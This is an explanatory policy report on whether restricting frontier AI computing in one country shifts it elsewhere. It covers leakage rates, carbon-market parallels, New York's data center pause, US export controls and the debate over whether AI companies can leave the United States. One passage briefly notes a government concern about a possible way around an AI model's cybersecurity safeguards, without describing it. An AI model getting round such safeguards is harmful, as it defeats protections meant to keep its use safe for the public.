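# Does restricting AI computing in one country move it to another?

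## How a national restriction can move an activity instead of ending it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A government that wants less of this work, or wants it done more carefully, can ban it, cap it, tax it, or withhold the land, electricity and chips it runs on. Most of these powers stop at the border, but the work is computation, which a company could in principle run in many countries. A restriction in one country might therefore reduce the world's total amount of frontier AI, or only move the same amount elsewhere.

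In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight, but disputes it. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay from the United Nations University, compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, but it names no developer that has avoided regulation this way.

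### The computing in question

Training builds a model by adjusting it as it processes vast amounts of data, in one very large computation. Inference runs the finished model for users, for instance each time a chatbot predicts the next word of an answer. One training run takes far more computing than one inference, but there are so many users that inference already took up most AI computing by early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both run on AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, which are specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most AI developers rent at least some of these chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a developer can send a computation to a foreign data center without relocating.

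AI chips are a tiny and distinctive part of the chip trade, which makes them convenient to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that in 2022 high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. An export control requires government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States used one to stop sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations.

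### What a firm can do about a restriction

A firm facing a national restriction can stop the restricted activity or comply with the rules, though complying may cause delay. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot came out roughly six months late while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

A restricted activity can also continue secretly in the same country or get its supplies illegally, though this is harder at a large scale. Cloud providers record which hardware a customer uses and for how many hours, because they bill for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes these records as highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A large training run on rented chips is therefore hard to hide from the cloud provider. A company that owns its data center has no cloud provider keeping such records, but its electricity supplier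 might still notice how much power it uses.

The other two options take the activity abroad, to a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country or region that allows what another has restricted. In relocation, the same firm moves existing machines, staff or its legal seat. The best-known candidate is Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban. In diversion, the firm keeps what it has and places its next investment elsewhere. The best-known candidate is the growth of data centers in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, after Singapore froze new ones. Diversion would be especially likely under a moratorium, a temporary stop on new approvals, because existing sites are usually spared. Both are forms of displacement, meaning activity that takes place in another jurisdiction because the first one restricted it.

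Critics of regulation often also use "displacement" to describe a restricted AI company that stays at home and shrinks while a foreign rival wins its customers and expands. This is better called substitution, because nothing has moved. ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets, describes the same process in heavy industry, where domestic firms lose market share to foreign competitors that face lighter constraints. The difference matters for policy because a government can try to stop a company from leaving, but that would not stop a foreign rival from expanding. However, a rival that was already building as fast as it could may have little room to expand in response, in which case the restriction did not cause its growth.

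### The leakage rate

Climate economists met this problem first, since a country that puts a price on carbon may lose its steelworks to a country that does not. IPCC (2007), the fourth assessment by the UN's climate panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. Carried over to computing:

leakage rate = (increase abroad that the restriction causes) ÷ (decrease at home that it causes)

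If a freeze on new data centers removes 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity at home and causes 70 MW of new capacity abroad, the leakage rate is 70%, and the world ends up with 30 MW less than it would otherwise have had. At a rate of 100%, the freeze would only move the computing, and above 100% it would increase the total.

The numerator is the hard part to measure because it includes only building caused by the freeze. Counting 70 MW of new building across the border is not enough to measure leakage, since developers might have built some or all of it anyway.

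| Part of the 70 MW that developers would have built anyway | Part that the freeze caused | Leakage rate | Net cut worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 MW | 70 MW | 70% | 30 MW |
| 50 MW | 20 MW | 20% | 80 MW |
| 70 MW | 0 MW | 0% | 100 MW |

An observer would see the same 70 MW in every row. The AI data center industry is growing in many countries at once, so the naive count will tend to overstate leakage, perhaps by a lot.

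The denominator has a similar weakness. If developers had applied for 100 MW but could have found grid connections for only 50, the freeze removed 50 MW, and the 20 MW in the middle row would mean leakage of 40%. CEESE's *Carbon leakage* reproduces a definition from the International Energy Agency that deals with both problems by counting only changes that result from the policy, abroad and at home. Applying it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, and people with different interests will estimate that differently.

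Modelled rates for carbon vary widely. The IPCC reports a rate of 10.5% from one model of the Kyoto Protocol, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 15%, and rates between 25% and 130% from another. The second model assumed increasing returns to scale and products that buyers treat as interchangeable. The IPCC considered such high rates unlikely in practice, partly because governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to leave. It also cited a review which found that transport costs, local market conditions and product variety all favour local production.

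The lower figures from the carbon models are not a reliable guide to AI. A model's output crosses borders at almost no cost, and training is expensive while copies are cheap, which looks like a strong case of increasing returns. But the necessary chips and specialists are much harder to obtain than the output is to ship, which makes relocation harder. The carbon models do not show which effect is stronger.

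Studies of carbon leakage point to a kind of leakage that doesn't require any firm to move. One study in the IPCC's survey traced most of the leakage it found to world energy prices. When some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more. In AI, the same could happen through the supply of chips. If manufacturers can sell every AI chip they make, the chips that a restricted country doesn't buy go to other buyers. A freeze on sites alone could then have a leakage rate near 100% when measured in chips, although the new owners might not use them for frontier training.

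### When a firm leaves

Whether a particular firm moves comes down to a comparison of profits. Wagner, Muûls and colleagues (2012), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, wrote the comparison down for manufacturers under the EU's carbon market. Relocation pays if

π(domestic) < π(abroad) − cost of relocation

where π is profit. It helps to split these terms up. Let π₀ be the firm's profit with no restriction, C the cost of complying, M the cost of moving, V the value of the markets and supplies that it loses by going, and P the penalties it expects, meaning their size multiplied by the chance of incurring them. Staying earns π₀ − C and leaving earns π₀ − M − V − P. The firm therefore leaves if

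C > M + V + P

provided that it would still make money abroad, that is, if π₀ is greater than M + V + P. If it would not, and if complying costs more than the business is worth, the firm stops. Where the destination has rules of its own, C is only the difference between the two sets of compliance costs.

An example with invented numbers shows when a firm stays, moves or closes. Suppose π₀ is 100, M is 15, V is 25 and P is 10, so leaving costs M + V + P = 50. If a rule costs 20 to obey, the firm stays, because obeying costs less than leaving. A complete ban would cost the firm all 100, so it moves abroad. If V were 80, leaving would cost 105, and the same ban would make the firm close.

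A rule that costs 40 is too cheap to make the firm abandon its existing plant. But the next plant has not been built, so there is nothing to move, M no longer applies, and the threshold falls to at most 35. The firm keeps its existing plant and builds the next one abroad. This is a reason to expect diversion more often than relocation, and the carbon evidence is roughly consistent with it. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of the research, found after-the-fact evidence that investment had shifted in response to the EU's scheme and China's pilot schemes, while the findings on trade in goods were mixed.

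For a rule that requires safety testing of frontier AI, C looks small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the testing at about $25 million, against a guess of $25–75 billion for training OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6. These are one blogger's rough figures, but they imply that testing would cost 0.1% or less of the training bill, and C would still be small if the testing estimate were ten times too low. A ban or a tight cap is different, because complying could mean giving up the business itself.

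A US company would probably lose a lot by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists what a company would have to take with it to be fully independent (chips, employees, money and intellectual property) and what it would forfeit, including American banks, investors and suppliers. If the government forbids the move, the penalties could include prison. Leaving a market can also mean losing customers there. *Ignore the nay-sayers*, from the European policy institute CER, reports that big technology firms earn about a quarter of their global revenue in Europe, and that most firms that threaten to leave the EU market or withhold new services there backtrack fairly quickly.

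Firms can threaten to leave without meaning it, so managers' answers in less public settings are useful. Wagner and colleagues interviewed 770 managers in six European countries and asked whether carbon pricing would force them to outsource production or close their site. Trained interviewers scored the replies from 1 (no such effect) to 5 (complete closure). Most industries scored low, and the researchers found no evidence that making firms buy their permits at auction would cause an exodus. Vulnerability rose with an industry's carbon intensity. Exposure to foreign trade, which the European Commission had used as a warning sign, did not predict vulnerability on its own. The published version, *Industry compensation under relocation risk* (Martin, Muuls and colleagues, 2014), concluded that a government that pays firms to stay should direct the money to where it prevents the most damage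 from relocation. These findings concern a price on emissions, though, and managers facing a ban might have answered differently.

### Where the restriction attaches

The same firm can face very different values of M, V and P depending on what the government has chosen to restrict.

A restriction on the site withholds power, land or planning permission. A firm can escape it completely by building in another country. This breaks no law, and the firm can still sell to customers in the country it left, so V and P are close to zero and the cost of moving is the only deterrent.

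A ban on an activity usually applies only within the country's territory, so people and companies can escape it by moving the activity abroad. After they move, they risk punishment from that country only if it also pursues its own citizens and companies for what they do abroad.

A restriction on an input such as chips works differently, because it can still apply after the chips leave the country. The US export regulations, in the edition from GPO (2001), the federal government's printer, cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located". The text from BIS, the agency that runs the controls, also covers certain foreign-made products of American technology and software. Redwood Research points out that taking controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if the owner sells nothing, so a company that wanted to move its machines abroad could need permission from the US government.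 Replacements bought abroad could fall under the same rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes smuggling, using chips just outside the controlled list and renting computing in the cloud as ways around such controls. It predicts that, over a longer period, controls will strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain with no American parts. This would be extremely hard to do, but the controls would then cover much less.

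Last, a government can regulate who may sell to users in its market. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers companies that place AI models on the EU market, wherever they are located. Recital 22, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes, extends the act to those outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there, expressly to prevent circumvention. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai and kept its European customers would have the same duties as before. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) explains that capital can move away from a burdensome rule, but consumers cannot. The firm can escape the rule only by giving up the market, so its decision depends entirely on V.

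However, a market rule governs only what a company sells, so it doesn't cover a company that trains a model abroad and never offers the model or its output to European users. If building the model is itself dangerous, the EU can influence that company only through the prospect of losing European revenue.

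## The view that restrictions only move the work

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for large new data centers for up to a year. Her critics predicted that other places would gain from the pause, but they disagreed about which ones. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, a fellow Democrat, wrote "China wins", according to Fox Business' *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also argued that the pause would put the United States behind China, according to the description of a Fox News television interview, *Energy secretary criticizes New York’s data center ban amid AI race*. The remarks that Fox Business quotes from him, however, are about electricity prices. President Trump instead posted that the companies "are now being sought in Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona" and many other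 states, according to Reisman's *Trump knocks Hochul’s data center moratorium* (2026).

If the data centers go to Texas instead, the United States has as many as before and China gains nothing. China benefits only if they are built abroad, built late or never built. Yet in Fox Business's summary, critics warn both that the pause could weaken the country in the AI race and that it could push investment elsewhere.

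Trump predicts displacement, mostly through diversion. "China wins" is closer to a claim about substitution, and it needs different evidence.

### "The data centers will get built"

Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, said that data centers are "going to get built somewhere in the world" and that America might end up paying foreign countries tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year if it refused them, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Hochul’s Halt of Data Center Construction in New York*. His podcast interview was released five days before New York's pause. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said "the data centers will get built" in IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*, and expects centers barred from some states to go to others, or to Canada or Mexico. Danny Tobey, who chairs AI at the law firm DLA Piper, compares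 heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon.

Taken literally, this is a claim that the leakage rate is 100%. Supply and demand show what that would require. When a freeze removes capacity in one place, computing becomes scarcer and its price rises. Let s be the capacity that builders elsewhere add for each 1% rise in price, and d the capacity that users give up. The price rises until the two together fill the gap, so

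leakage rate = s ÷ (s + d)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a freeze removes 100 MW, and each 1% rise in price leads builders elsewhere to add 8 MW and users to give up 2 MW. The price then rises by 10%, builders elsewhere add 80 MW, and the leakage rate is 80%. If queues for grid connections limit new building elsewhere to 2 MW for each 1% rise, the price rises by 25%, builders add only 50 MW, and the leakage rate is 50%. The rate reaches 100% only if users give up nothing however high the price goes, or if builders elsewhere can supply any amount at today's price.

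Mueller doesn't expect that immediately. In the same interview, he warned that there might be a period with too few data centers, when cloud companies could not deliver the capacity they had promised and prices would rise. The leakage rate would be below 100% during that period and would climb as builders elsewhere found more land and power. The claim that "it will be built anyway" is therefore more plausible over five years than over one. A short pause might end before most of the replacement capacity existed.

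New York's pause could achieve its aims even if all the planned data centers moved to other states. Hochul wants to protect utility bills and water supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump calls New York pause on AI data centres ‘terrible decision’*, and a data center in Texas uses neither New York's electricity nor its water. New York would lose the jobs and taxes, and the investor Dan Loeb complained that the order was sending thousands of jobs "to red states". Moving the work defeats the purpose of a restriction only when the harm crosses borders too, as it would with a dangerous AI model.

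### "China wins"

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for frontier AI development to slow down. Trump answered that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). He also dismissed fears of AI going rogue as overblown and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", a remark reported in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Tech companies use a similar argument against state regulation (Fortune, 2026).

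China could win such a race without any leakage. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies carried on as planned, the restriction would cause no increase abroad. The world would have less frontier AI than otherwise, and China would still end up ahead. Someone who fears frontier AI wherever it is built could call this a success, but it would be a defeat for anyone who mainly fears Chinese leadership. Substitution in the strict sense requires Chinese developers to expand because of the American restriction, for example by winning customers or hiring researchers that American companies would have kept.

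The argument is weak when applied to New York alone. According to Pew figures in The Straits Times, the state had 148 of the more than 3,000 data centers operating in the United States in April 2026, or less than 5%. The pause lets those 148 keep running, and other states want the new ones.

A national slowdown is a more serious case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports, from 2025 data, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. With so small a gap, even a brief American pause might let Chinese developers catch up. The article instead argues from the same figures that a lead of only months is not worth abandoning safety rules for. The choice between these conclusions depends on how much such a short lead is worth, which the figures don't measure.

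The article also quotes Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who observe that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. Followers learn from openly released models, leaks and researchers who change jobs, and they would have less to learn from if the leaders paused. So China would probably advance more slowly once in front than it has while closing the gap. China also has binding rules for generative AI, dating from July 2023, but these seem to delay services more than block them, since 346 had registered by March 2025.

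Trump and smaller AI companies make different predictions about a freeze because they have different freezes in mind. Trump expects developers that are behind to overtake the leaders if a freeze binds only Americans. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR, in a report carried by WKAR, that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. That freeze would bind his own institute, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates and whose model he puts about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a freeze bound those two companies but not the institute, their work could move to the institute or to Chinese developers.

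### How companies play governments against each other

*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, explains how companies can help create the permissive jurisdictions that the speakers so far mostly treat as already existing. It models regulation as a game in three steps. A government first regulates conduct within its own territory, where enforcement is cheapest. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to supply customers in the first. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad. The US Congress extended its law abroad in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The resulting CLOUD Act lets American law enforcement demand data from US-based companies wherever they store it.

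Their closest parallel to AI training is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could claim fair use, and then showed snippets to readers in Europe. European copyright law is territorial, so it didn't apply to the scanning, which the authors liken to training. The EU's AI Act requires AI developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the authors think it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU. If it doesn't, a company could similarly escape part of a market rule by moving its training while keeping its European customers. But Google Books is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because an American company would probably have done much of its scanning in America anyway.

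Other governments' interests change once companies can influence them, because a company that gains by moving can share the gain with its host. The paper's example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland more reason to keep taxes and regulation light, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

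A company's gain from leaving is C − (M + V + P), where C is the cost of complying, M the cost of moving, V the cost of lost markets and P the expected penalties. In the earlier example, complying with a ban would cost the company 100 and leaving would cost 50, so it could offer a host country anything less than 50 in taxes, jobs or new power plants and still be better off leaving. The host accepts if the offer is worth more than the harm it expects to suffer. If the danger from a frontier model is spread across the world, a small country bears only a small share of it, so it might accept an offer far below the total harm.

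Lancieri and colleagues describe four arrangements that could result worldwide. Each leaves companies with a different amount to gain from moving.

| Arrangement | When it arises | The authors' example | What a company could gain by moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | A little, since complying is cheap too |
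| International harmonization | Conflicting rules become costly for everyone | Merger review | Little, unless it moves to a country outside the agreement |
| One country's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | Companies prefer a single product, and other governments don't mind | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU rule | Little, as long as it wants that country's customers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China | Potentially a lot, for work that doesn't depend on the strict country's market |

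They expect fragmentation for AI, with occasional cooperation between countries that share interests. They warn that companies may play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog by legal scholars, describes a related tactic in which companies operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries.

This account supports only part of the displacement view. The authors think evasion is relatively rare, even among firms that sell digital goods, partly because firms expect governments to respond, but they don't estimate how rare. They also argue that evasion costs more when a business depends on large physical assets that a government can seize, and less when its product is digital. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because its product is digital but is made in very large physical plants. The authors expected the chip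 shortage to ease and data to become the bigger constraint, which would make physical sites matter less. But Mueller was still warning of insufficient GPU capacity in 2026.

In a shorter version of the argument, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. If so, the United States, whose restrictions American critics fear most, has also been the most attractive host. Companies leaving Europe could move there, but it is less obvious where companies leaving the United States would go.

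### What the carbon evidence suggests

Economists have tested a similar prediction for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules raise the cost of dirty production, so dirty industries shift to countries with laxer rules. This shift can happen through substitution or diversion as well as relocation. Carbon leakage is the most relevant comparison for frontier AI, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted.

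The models described earlier give leakage estimates from 5% to 130%, depending on their assumptions. Studies of actual policies have mostly found modest effects. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The carbon market review and the manager interviews discussed earlier broadly support this, though the carbon market review found that some investment shifted.

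A small effect doesn't prove a low leakage rate, though. If a weak carbon price cuts emissions at home by 2 million tonnes and raises them abroad by 1 million, researchers may struggle to detect either change, even though the leakage rate is 50%. The studies do show that carbon prices at the levels governments have set haven't driven industry abroad on a large scale. Several things kept industry from moving, and most of them would do less to keep computing from moving.

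Cement and steel are heavy, so a foreign producer has to beat the domestic price by more than the cost of shipping. Domestic computing has almost no such protection, because sending a model's output abroad costs almost nothing.

European governments gave many manufacturers free carbon permits, so the firms most likely to leave paid much less than the full carbon price. A government that capped computing could likewise give AI companies free tradable permits. This wouldn't work with a ban, because exempting the companies most likely to leave would exempt the ones it was meant to stop.

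Existing facilities tie AI companies to a location less than they tie steelmakers. A steelworks lasts for decades, and its owner will often run it at a reduced profit rather than abandon it. Data center buildings last too, but the AI chips inside them lose much of their value within several years. The industry is also growing so fast that much of the capacity it will use hasn't been built yet, and so doesn't tie companies to a site. The Straits Times cites a Pew count of another 1,500 American data centers in development, about half the number already operating.

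Carbon prices were often a small part of a firm's costs, and safety testing would probably be a small part of an AI developer's. Evidence from carbon pricing is therefore a better guide to the effects of a testing rule than to those of a ban.

The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that more than cover the cost of complying, in which case a firm has no reason to leave. A cap on computing could also prompt innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that limits on hardware pushed Chinese developers towards methods that need far fewer resources. A company under a cap could do the same without moving abroad, and the cap would then slow frontier AI by less than its size suggests.

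The carbon record is less reassuring about computing than it first appears, though it leaves out the scarce chips and specialists that make an AI company harder to move.

### When the view is strongest

A restriction is most likely to move work elsewhere when complying is very burdensome, moving is easy, another government wants the business, and the company can keep its customers after it leaves. A data center planned for New York meets all four conditions. The pause blocks the project there for up to a year, nothing has been built that would have to move, Trump could name four states seeking the companies, and a center in any of them could still serve New Yorkers. "It will be built anyway" is therefore a good prediction, provided that the other states have enough spare electricity and don't adopt pauses of their own. According to IT Brew, 26 states had passed or were considering moratoriums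 or other guardrails.

A national ban on training frontier models would clearly meet only the first condition, by giving developers a strong motive to leave. A developer that left would need a host country that could supply chips and electricity on the same scale, and the government it left could try to cut it off from its chips and its American customers.

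## The view that frontier AI companies cannot leave the United States

In a post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the US government could easily stop a frontier AI company from leaving, and probably would. The company might want to leave because of democratic backsliding, officials using government power against it, or strict federal rules, including rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the argument is right, AI companies can't use the threat of leaving to bargain with the government.

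In the earlier formula, a company leaves if complying costs more than the sum of moving (M), lost markets (V) and expected penalties (P). Redwood Research in effect claims that the president can raise M and P until leaving always costs more than complying. If so, a company facing a ban on frontier training would have to close that part of its business.

### How the president could block a move

The argument assumes that the company wants to be out of the US government's reach. A company that opened a head office in Toronto but kept training its models on Amazon's machines in Virginia would still be within reach, because the government could give orders to Amazon. To get out of reach, the company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.

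The president can change the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover AI chips. Redwood Research points out that the government has already used them to cut off exports to the Chinese company Huawei. To control the money, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Even a company that left its chips behind would need a foreign landlord, bank or cloud provider, so almost any move would involve a transaction he could block.

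Neither step needs a vote in Congress, but nationalizing the company would. Redwood Research therefore expects that the government could stop AI companies from leaving some time before it could nationalize them.

The company couldn't leave unnoticed either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need to move millions from a small number of data centers that the government could easily watch. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate their departure. Any American bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would be breaking the law too.

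The remaining option is to abandon the assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks a company that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centers, have almost all their AI data centers in the United States, although Redwood says it has no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing is. Replacing the chips would be hard because the US government could pressure the manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software. Major international banks would also have to refuse the company as a customer if they wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

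Finally, Redwood Research predicts that the president would use these powers. It compares a frontier company's departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It notes that Anthropic was threatened with losing all its defense contracts for disputing terms of use with the Pentagon, and expects a much harsher reaction to a company that left the country. It thinks this would be true even if the company moved to an allied country, since the United States has previously threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China.

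### What export law forbids today

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", so Redwood Research is right that a company moving its own chips would be exporting them. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If the government controlled a company's methods, the company could need a license to share them with a foreign engineer in its San Francisco office.

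But an export needs a license only if the regulations require one for that item and destination. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporting advanced GPUs to about 45 countries requires a license, whoever the user is. These are mostly countries that Washington considers security risks or likely places for chips to be diverted to China. So a company could probably ship its chips to Canada or Britain today without a license, unless the government intervened.

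In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

So the president has the power the argument needs, but he hasn't yet used it to close off most allied countries. He could do so much faster than a company could move its data centers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains. The department announced its November 2026 chip rule on a Sunday and had it in force by Thursday, before taking public comments.

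The November rule also penalizes companies for leaving the United States, perhaps by accident. It requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. An American company that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose this exemption for its data center there.

### The letter to Anthropic

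The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by writing to it. On June 12, 2026, it sent such a letter to Anthropic, a frontier developer that was not trying to leave the United States. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees.

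The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic indicated the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks. The government's letter didn't order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). The government withdrew the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

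This episode is good evidence of how fast the executive can act. One letter, without a vote or published rule, led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models the same day. A similar letter could forbid a company to send its models to a new office abroad. The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company were determined to leave the country, because Anthropic complied at once and the order lasted only 18 days.

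### The limits of emergency powers

Unlike export controls, IEEPA requires the president to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company's decision to leave might not qualify, because it is made in the United States. Redwood Research argues that the government has interpreted this requirement broadly, and that frontier AI outside American control would probably count as a threat.

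However, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026, ruling 6–3 that it doesn't authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). President Trump had used the law to impose tariffs after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. Redwood Research considers blocking a company from leaving significantly different, because that would be an absolute restriction, whereas tariffs are taxes. The law firm Paul, Weiss's reading of the decision supports this view. According to the firm, the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress.

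A freeze on a departing company's money looks much more like regulation than taxation, so the ruling probably wouldn't prevent it. The company might still challenge the freeze, for example by arguing that no foreigner has an interest in a transfer between its own offices.

Even a successful court challenge might come too late. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That ruling came about ten months after Trump announced the "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025. A frontier company whose accounts were frozen for ten months could lose its position even if it eventually won.

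### Whether the models themselves can leave

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. No general rule now makes it illegal to move weights abroad, although Redwood Research states that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal.

With some exceptions, the AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export a model's weights to any destination if the model was unpublished and trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The government never enforced this requirement, and the November 2026 rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. To stop a company from sending its weights to London, the government would probably need a letter like Anthropic's or an emergency order.

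The government would also need to act before the company copies its model weights abroad. Moving a million chips takes months, but weights are a file that can be copied much faster, and a later ban can't bring the copy back. A company that serves foreign customers from foreign data centers may already have a copy there.

Redwood Research expects the government to arrest the leaders responsible if a company moved its model weights abroad. It expects the government to notice because a highly capable model that appeared without a long training run would be suspicious. The threat of arrest would deter executives only if a ban was already in place. The better reply is that a company that got its weights out but not its chips could run its current model for a while but would struggle to train the next one.

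### Objections to the argument

A company could move its legal seat abroad and keep renting American data centers, which export law mostly allows. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing isn't an export, because nothing is shipped to the customer. The November rule departs from this advice only for customers based in China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. WilmerHale doubts that the department has clear authority even for that, since the department had supported a bill to grant such authority and Congress hasn't passed it.

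Redwood Research argues that a company that moves its legal seat abroad but still trains in American data centers hasn't escaped US regulation. If the United States capped training runs in its data centers, the cap would apply to Canadian and American tenants alike. Moving the legal seat would help only against rules that depend on a company's nationality.

Employees can also leave as individuals. Redwood Research accepts that its measures probably wouldn't stop people from going abroad with their own money, but doubts that they could compete with their former companies using only what they remember. This seems right for a team that starts without chips or funding, but is less convincing if the researchers join a foreign developer that already has both. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in France, and the US government didn't stop them. Gradual departures are harder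 to prevent than a sudden exodus, because a few resignations a month attract far less attention.

The objection I would weigh most heavily, if one had to choose, is political.

 

The president might not want to stop the company, since the Trump administration has often favored selling chips abroad. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that could have required foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. But eight months later the administration tightened the export controls.

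Redwood Research gives three reasons why leniency about chip exports wouldn't extend to a company leaving the United States. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and taxes to the country, while a departure takes them away. Officials can defend chip exports as a way to make other countries rely on American technology. And the government can stop chip exports later, but it can hardly make a company come back.

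These are good reasons to expect most presidents to object. But a president can choose whether to use these powers, so the outcome also depends on whether he wanted the restriction. A president who had capped frontier training himself would have good reason to stop companies from evading the cap. If Congress had imposed the cap over his veto, he could undermine it by letting companies leave.

### Departures that these powers would not stop

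A company can build its next data center abroad without leaving the United States. Redwood Research expects a backlash even against gradual moves, but current rules allow many of them. American companies can send advanced chips to their own data centers in Malaysia or Brazil without a license, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. The Biden administration's requirement that companies keep at least half their computing in the United States no longer applies. If the government froze new data centers at home but allowed these exports, a large amount of computing could shift abroad without anyone defying the president.

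This kind of diversion wouldn't free the company from US government control, however. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use of American chips abroad as a new transfer that needs a license. A president might therefore still be able to limit what a company did with its chips in Malaysia, even though building there could let it avoid a freeze on American sites.

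The Redwood argument is about relocation, but developers already based outside the United States don't need to relocate. Substitution could therefore happen even if the argument is entirely correct.

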